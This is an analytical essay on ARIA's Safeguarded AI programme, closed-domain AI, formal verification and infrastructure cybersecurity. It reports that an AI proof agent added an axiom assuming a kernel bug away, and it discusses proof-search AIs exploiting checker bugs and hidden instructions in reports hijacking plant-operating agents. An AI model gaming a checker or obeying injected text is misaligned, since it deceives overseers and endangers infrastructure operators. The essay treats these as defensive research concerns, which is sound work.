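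The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that even over six generations of models, this would add up to only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

ARIA's model gives little reason to restrict alone. If only one side restricts, the risk of an accident falls only from 50% to about 47.5%, because the unrestricted side nearly always wins. However, the model assumes that the players are equal and that neither influences the other. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. If a leader that restricted alone still had more than about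 a 37% chance of winning, instead of the model's 5%, restricting would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Häggström's advice is therefore more convincing for a leader whose rivals depend on its work than for one of several closely matched companies.

Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This common arms-race objection applies more strongly to a closed-domain rule, which would last for years and exclude most military uses.

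American legislators have taken up pacing as well. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
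- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

These proposals would regulate how quickly companies develop models and which tests a model must pass, but none would confine capable AI to closed domains. A model that passed the tests could still write software, advise customers or run a power station. A licensing agency could perhaps approve a model only for certain uses, but Hashim and colleagues don't mention such a plan.

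Amodei's waiting period comes closest to a closed-domain rule, because it restricts what companies may do with a model they have already trained. But it forbids only one use for a few months, whereas a closed-domain rule would forbid all but a few uses for years. Companies can accept the waiting period without giving up their main products, yet Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive recommended.

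## What happened when a public programme tried this route?

In 2024 ARIA committed £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to produce a working example of a closed-domain AI with a proven guarantee, which the companies and legislators debating how to pace AI did not have. Less than halfway through the programme, ARIA cancelled the two parts that were supposed to train such an AI and use it in a physical system.

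### What ARIA promised

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple promised a proof-of-concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI that controlled a system, or advised the people who did, would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that domain would also have to be worth billions of pounds. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio channels in 5G networks. At the launch, Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said that a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA, 2024).

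Dalrymple divided the work into three parts and aimed each one at a common objection.

| Part | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that experts who aren't mathematicians can use to write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better results than uncertified ones |
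| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because mainstream AI would be available | An organisation that runs one in production |

He thought success with any one of these would make the programme valuable. He also wanted to change expectations. He estimated that people expected this route to take 30 years and provide 3% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He hoped a successful programme would move those figures to 13 years and 6%, just inside the limits at which he expected rivals to start cooperating. The programme therefore tested both a strategy and a technical method, and either can fail without the other.

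### Nine teams look for customers

Dalrymple started work on applications early so that the needs of real users would shape the tools. The call for proposals, in August 2024, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects of 12 to 15 months. In a second phase, two to four teams would work full-time to build a proof of concept and then a product, with a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (the call contains both figures). As a stretch goal, Dalrymple wanted a real operator to be using one of these systems by 2028.

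The call listed twenty fields, including railway signals, water systems and the bioreactors that make vaccines. Some, such as epidemiology and school curricula, could never be closed domains. The call excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible.

Nobody expected a verified controller from the first phase. The AI tools didn't exist yet, so the teams had to write their models and specifications by hand. Each team developing a product had to produce a graded series of test problems, obtain data, design tests to compare a new controller with current practice, and find a credible route to deployment.

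Nine teams were working by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). If they shared the whole budget equally, each would have received about £600,000.

Two of the nine were at Oxford. One was SAGEflex, the project on coordinating car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. *SAGEflex* cites an estimate from an International Energy Agency initiative that flexible demand could cut the cost of reinforcing the world's grids by $270 billion by 2040. The project has produced a learning method but no safety proof.

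The other Oxford team, under Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, studied AI that manages business processes. They planned to describe a process as a set of steps with probabilities and to analyse it with PRISM, a verification tool. If an AI sends one insurance claim in 50 to the wrong department, for example, and the staff there miss one such mistake in ten, then one claim in 500 goes wrong. PRISM can do this calculation for processes with too many branches to work out by hand. But engineers can't set the one-in-ten figure as they can set the power of a heater, because it depends on staff, who may check less carefully once they have come to trust the AI.

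ARIA has publicised the supply-chain team, SAILS, more than the others. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead the team. ARIA reports that they interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and picked out the most promising uses for a guaranteed AI. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

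The first phase was meant to find out what customers want, and eighty interviews are good evidence of that, but not of whether a proof would hold. ARIA's account of SAILS includes no comparison with existing operations and no safety bound. A drug supply chain is also hard to close because it runs through many companies, and a model of it has to include suppliers and hauliers that nobody in the project controls. A single warehouse or filling line would be much easier to close.

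### November 2025: the machine-learning award

The largest award in the original plan was £18 million for machine learning. It would have gone to one non-profit organisation that met strict security and governance standards. The organisation was to adapt frontier models to every step of the gatekeeper workflow, including training controllers that a verifier could check. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. In its April 2025 call for these teams, ARIA (2025) still described the goal as a demonstration in critical physical systems worth billions of pounds.

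ARIA cancelled the award in November, shortly before full proposals were due. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the applicants. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and Dalrymple and Gur both agreed that they should.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had exceeded expectations too. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that a specialised team would spend £18 million to develop them at about the same time.

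This is mildly encouraging for the technical method, because the workflow needs an AI that can draft models and search for proofs, and it doesn't matter who trains that AI. However, Dalrymple said "many" of the abilities, not all. AI companies have good commercial reasons to improve at code and mathematics, but less reason to work out how to train a small, verifiable controller for a power grid. That work may still need its own funding, unless general models become good enough to do it on request.

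### Early 2026: the physical applications

ARIA then reviewed the rest of the programme and dropped the second phase of applications, including the call for two to four teams to build something an operator could use. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. The main focus of the applications work moved to cybersecurity.

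Here the stated reason was different. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a way of supplying AI that would be much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface, where customers can ask a model for anything. According to ARIA, AI had since advanced faster than it projected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that the public might not get open access to high-risk dual-use AI. (Dual-use AI can serve harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones.)

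Suppose a grid company runs a verified dispatcher that engineers built with the help of a frontier model. The proof protects the company's customers from the dispatcher's mistakes. But if anyone can rent the same model through a chat window, an attacker can use it to look for weaknesses in the grid, and the proof doesn't help. A closed domain lowers the risk from misuse only if it replaces open access to the model, rather than being sold alongside it.

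ARIA's sentence leaves out a step, because fast progress alone doesn't show that dangerous models will be openly available. Their developers could decide not to release them. Presumably ARIA means that companies have kept releasing their models as the models became more capable. Companies and governments could, in principle, change that practice.

### A new director and a new thesis

Between the November announcement and May 2026, Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him as programme director. ARIA says the core mission and the existing tooling contracts did not change.

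In May, Ammann published the second version of the thesis. It moves the £18 million into tooling, which is now fully funded, and reduces the three parts to two, tooling and applications. It also gives a second reason for the change of course, which was not in the November interview: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme will therefore try to make society more resilient to AI rather than persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

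Ammann offers no evidence for that judgement, though governments' failure to take up even a slowdown later in the year is consistent with it. In the original plan, Dalrymple had expected the demonstration to create the consensus, so cancelling it because nobody agrees yet looks circular. The argument is still defensible because of the word "timely". If AI is developing faster than ARIA projected, a power company that adopts a verified controller in 2028 may persuade people too late to affect how the most capable models reach the market.

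The new thesis is less ambitious about physical systems. Success now means "credible proof points" during the programme, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after it ends. By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, more than two and a half times what it had set aside for the second phase of physical applications. ARIA has also moved the programme from its Mathematics for Safe AI research area to another called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

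### What the change of course is evidence of

The programme was meant to offer the world a substitute for general deployment, but its leaders concluded that the world would not wait for one. Their conclusion carries more weight than a critic's would, because they wanted the plan to succeed and still had money to spend on it. It supports the objection that closed domains can't compete with open-world AI. In terms of ARIA's own game, the leaders no longer expected enough players to choose restriction in time.

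ARIA stopped before anyone could test the technical method, so the programme did not show whether it works. No organisation received the money to train the learned controller, and the second-phase teams that were supposed to get one into production were never chosen. ARIA therefore never reached the point of trying to put a guaranteed AI in charge of a physical system.

Only the tooling has continued as planned. In June 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, which are meant to lead to a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. ARIA-funded researchers have published useful mathematics, such as Capucci and Myers's rule for combining certificates. It will not be clear before 2027 whether an engineer at a power company could use the resulting tool.

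One of Dalrymple's reasons for choosing software, the much faster feedback in information technology, does matter for closed domains in practice. He wants results sooner because he now expects AI to change society sooner than he once did. The new cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, while the application teams had a year or more just to establish what customers needed and write the first models. Anyone who wants to put an AI in charge of a grid or a chemical plant also has to win over its operator and insurers. Better AI may not speed that up much, so the method may arrive slowly even if it works.

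Success in cybersecurity won't settle the matter either, because the new projects can succeed without testing the assumption that caused most trouble in the physical examples, that the model describes the real plant. According to the 2024 call, the world model for verified software is already implicit in the logic of the specification. The designers of a programming language decide what each instruction does, but no one controls how much rain falls into a tank.

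ARIA has not entirely abandoned physical systems. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes energy dispatch, grid modelling, transmission planning, water systems and industrial process control. But she plans to enter these fields only once the tools have matured, and in May she had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends in December of that year. The first-phase pilots took at least a year, even though nobody attempted a working controller, so a new call in early 2027 would leave time for about one more round of pilots. ARIA will therefore probably not have funded a guaranteed AI that runs part of a grid by 2028.

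## Would verified infrastructure protect society from AI used elsewhere?

The argument for ARIA's cybersecurity projects doesn't depend on anyone restricting AI. Suppose companies sell powerful general models to everyone, and some customers use them to attack power stations, waterworks and railways, or a model attacks them without being told to. If engineers have proved that nobody can take over the control systems of this infrastructure through a network, those models can do much less harm. The aim is to keep capable AI out of the places where it could do the most damage, rather than to keep it inside a boundary.

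Hardening infrastructure avoids the stag hunt between rivals. A water company that hardens its pumps is safer whatever other companies and states do, so it doesn't have to trust them first. But this protection is more limited than what Dalrymple originally promised, because it removes some of AI's possible targets without making the AI itself less dangerous.

In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that defenders could have a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires". Today a defender has to secure every way in, because an attacker needs only one. But these attacks depend on finding an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that it never does anything else, no such input exists.

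ARIA's definition excludes attacks that rely on tricking staff, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers, or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect software everywhere would leave well over half of the damage, even if attackers never changed their methods.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

The main evidence that verified software can withstand a determined attacker comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that Ammann pointed to. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles and then gave professional hackers, the Red Team, repeated chances to break in. (Kathleen Fisher led HACMS, and ARIA later chose her as its chief executive.)

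The Red Team first had six weeks of access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took over a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer.

Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it had no memory errors, which hackers commonly exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or from an unauthorised sender. They also proved that every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors. The Red Team spent another six weeks on this version and couldn't break in.

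The second round was more realistic because it included unverified software, as most real systems do. The quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4, the verified kernel, or operating system core, that controls what every other program can access. The kernel divided the computer into two compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. Boeing engineers set up an unmanned helicopter, large enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way.

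This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if a break-in had already succeeded. During one quadcopter flight it destroyed the camera application. But in six weeks it never got out of the compartment or disrupted either aircraft's flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

In the last round, engineers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The geofence kept working even when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera came with it preinstalled.

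In the first two rounds of tests, the attackers couldn't touch the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The proofs covered only the software, so a gust of wind or a broken rotor could still bring the aircraft down. The attackers were also people working for six weeks a decade ago, and today's AI could provide a harder test. A stronger attacker wouldn't invalidate the proofs, but it would be more likely to find where the engineers' assumptions fail.

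### What seL4 cost

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. According to Fisher and colleagues, the designers spent two person-years writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving their tools. At 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, an operating system with 30 million lines would take 33,000 person-years.

The designers proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification requires, that it enforces the access rights it is given, and that the compiled program behaves like the source code. They kept the kernel small by leaving things out, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover complex parts outside the kernel, such as memory management.

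The kernel also enforces whatever configuration it receives. If an engineer mistakenly gives the camera application access to the motors, seL4 will allow it. In Poland, attackers moved between sites through a badly configured private network, and a verified kernel would have been little help there.

### Software that AI wrote and proved

AI has since greatly reduced the human work that proofs require. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent under 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4's proof and tools. Per line of code, that is less than a twentieth of the human time. The comparison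 somewhat overstates AI's effect, because seL4's designers had to invent many of their methods and also proved that one compartment can't spy on another, which the xv6 proof doesn't cover.

The agents wrote most of a 1.6-million-line proof. A proof checker called Rocq verifies it, so people only have to read the theorem and what its statement depends on, which is about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. That is more lines to trust than the kernel itself contains, but every program for that type of processor can share the same model.

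The researchers still did the difficult design work. Agents were poor at finding useful abstractions, and when the goal was vague they produced lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. One agent hit a bug in the kernel, failed to recognise it, and added an axiom that assumed the problem away. The theorem about recovering from a crash was worthless because it assumed that each restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

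Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar savings at a German security company. AI agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including encryption and secure network connections, and a prover checked 49,280 claims about it. Three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use. One of them took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer would have needed about six weeks to write it. For most of the collection, however, the proofs show only that the software is free of errors such as overflows, not that it computes the right answer.

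Other work also suggests that the effort required is becoming a weak reason not to verify a small, important program. Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety checker for a programming language in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months (Lean, 2026). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents, with no special training in proofs, did better than systems built for verification.

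### A firewall, and a team to attack it

Dalrymple's first idea for using these tools was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA says it is meant to secure connections between two points over the open internet. A grid company might put one device in its control room and another at a substation, each proven to accept only permitted messages from the other. The connection would then behave much like the private wire it replaced.

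The 2026 call widened this to any software where a proof would protect many other systems. ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" that build verified components, at £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team that attacks them. A cycle lasts eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, the blue team writes a component and proves it secure against a stated kind of attacker. The red team can watch everything.
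2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component, then reports what it tried and what worked.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

The red team is included because an attack can still succeed against a component with a valid proof. ARIA says the usual reasons are an incomplete specification, an attack route nobody considered, or an assumption that fails once the component is in use. Blue teams must also publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can look for the same gaps.

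One suggested target is the proof checker itself. An AI that searches for proofs is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one, so it may stumble on a bug that lets it "prove" something false. Everything else in the programme depends on the checker having no such bug. ARIA scheduled the first cycle for September 2026, so there has been little time for results.

### Where attackers would go instead

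Attackers can turn to whatever nobody has verified. Suppose a waterworks has ten programs that outsiders can reach, and each gives attackers an independent 10% chance of breaking in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in is 65%. Verifying nine of the ten reduces it to 10%. If attackers then concentrate on the last one and double their chances, it rises to 20%, still far below 65%. But if they can buy a stolen password that works everywhere, verification hardly changes anything. The helicopter's compartments address this better than verifying programs one by one, because they limit the damage after a break-in.

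Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, and replacing them may mean shutting down the plant. ARIA therefore favours parts that engineers can add in front of existing machines, and Fisher and colleagues compare this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. A verified gateway can protect an unverified pump controller, but only from messages that pass through the gateway, not from those sent by a technician's laptop plugged in behind it.

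AI may eventually allow engineers to verify the old software directly. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, but the agents verified it with few changes, working from the compiled program. A similar proof for a 1990s pump controller would need a precise model of its processor, and that model may not exist.

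*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three obstacles: missing tools, cost, and operators who don't adopt verified code even when it exists. AI helps with the first two, but better tools and less expensive proofs don't guarantee that anyone will use the verified code.

The specification may also omit the property that the attacker exploits. In Philipp's collection, an agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol that administrators use to control computers remotely, and swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. A test with a standard SSH program exposed the mistake, because the first encrypted message failed. But the proofs and that test would both miss a flaw that doesn't break the connection, such as encryption whose timing reveals the key, so Philipp had to build separate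 checks for timing.

Hardening control systems would offer little protection against some of the worst uses of AI, because they don't require breaking into those systems. A model could persuade an engineer to open a valve, and the command would come from an authorised person. Someone who used AI to design a biological virus would need a laboratory, but not access to the water supply.

### When the repair causes the failure

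The usual alternative to proving software secure is to patch each flaw after someone finds it, and AI is finding flaws very quickly. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month. When Goldstein ran technology for the city of Chicago, his staff would let others try a patch first, in case it broke something. He thinks waiting is now too risky, because attackers were exploiting recent flaws in PHP, a language behind much of the web, within days.

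A string of outages in November 2026 shows how much can be disrupted when infrastructure fails. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others, and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The organisations found no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

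Only one of the outages has a reported connection to flaws that AI found. The National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that staff had been patching systems after the PHP warning and that some of the systems did "not come back up". The evidence that AI-driven patching causes outages is thin so far, but it is easy to see how it could.

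Suppose a power company receives 200 patches a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage if the company installs it at once, for an average of one outage a year. Waiting two weeks, while others discover the bad patches, cuts the risk to 0.1% each, or 0.2 outages a year. If attackers exploit one flaw in 1,000 during those two weeks, waiting also leads to 0.2 break-ins a year, but is still clearly the better policy. If AI helps them exploit one in 100, waiting leads to two break-ins a year. The company should then patch at once and accept five times as many outages as before.

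Verified software improves both sides of this tradeoff because it needs fewer patches. If it removed the need for 180 of the 200, patching immediately would cause only 0.1 outages a year. A proof can also show that a patch is sound before anyone installs it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the way xv6 deletes files but were unsure that their fix wouldn't break something else. Once the proof succeeded with the fix included, they were confident enough to add it to the public version. After each change to the kernel, an agent repaired the whole proof within several hours.

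However, their theorem covers only what the system must never do. It would hold for a kernel that never produced any output, so it wouldn't catch a patch that stops a computer from starting, which is what Clayton described. For a power station or an air traffic network, stopping is often the harm people fear most. Engineers there also need to prove that the system keeps working, as the HACMS team did for messages to the motors, or at least test it thoroughly.

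Installing verified components is a large change to working systems. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about ARIA's programme, describes a hypothetical effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. If operators rush the installation, they could cause the kind of outage they are trying to prevent.

### Which defences need AI inside the plant?

Most of these defences need no AI in the plant at all.

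| Defence | What engineers prove | Needs a model of the physical plant? | Needs AI to run the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified gateway | Only permitted messages get through | No | No |
| Verified kernel | Compromised programs can't reach critical ones | No | No |
| Verified limit, such as a minimum stopping distance | The equipment stays within the limit for every command | Yes | No |
| AI controller with a decision module | Every action leaves a way back to safety | Yes | Yes |

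For the gateway and the kernel, AI writes code and proofs on a developer's computer, and the finished program is ordinary software. These two defences also have the best evidence. A verified limit on the equipment needs the kind of world model that closed domains rely on, but it works equally well when people run the plant. It is the only one of the first three that still helps when an attacker has a valid password, because it applies no matter who sent the command.

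An AI controller might help if attacks came too fast for people to handle, for example by rebalancing a grid after thirty wind farms went offline at once. That is a reason to want AI with safety guarantees in a control room, though simpler automatic controls might be enough.

Verified infrastructure is more closely connected to closed domains if operators adopt AI for other reasons, such as saving fuel. A general agent that reads maintenance reports and can operate pumps gives attackers a new way in. They could hide instructions in a report, and a verified gateway would let the report through because it was a permitted message in the correct format. A company that has hardened its network would therefore still need either a narrow controller that can't read such text or a proven check on everything the agent does to the pumps.
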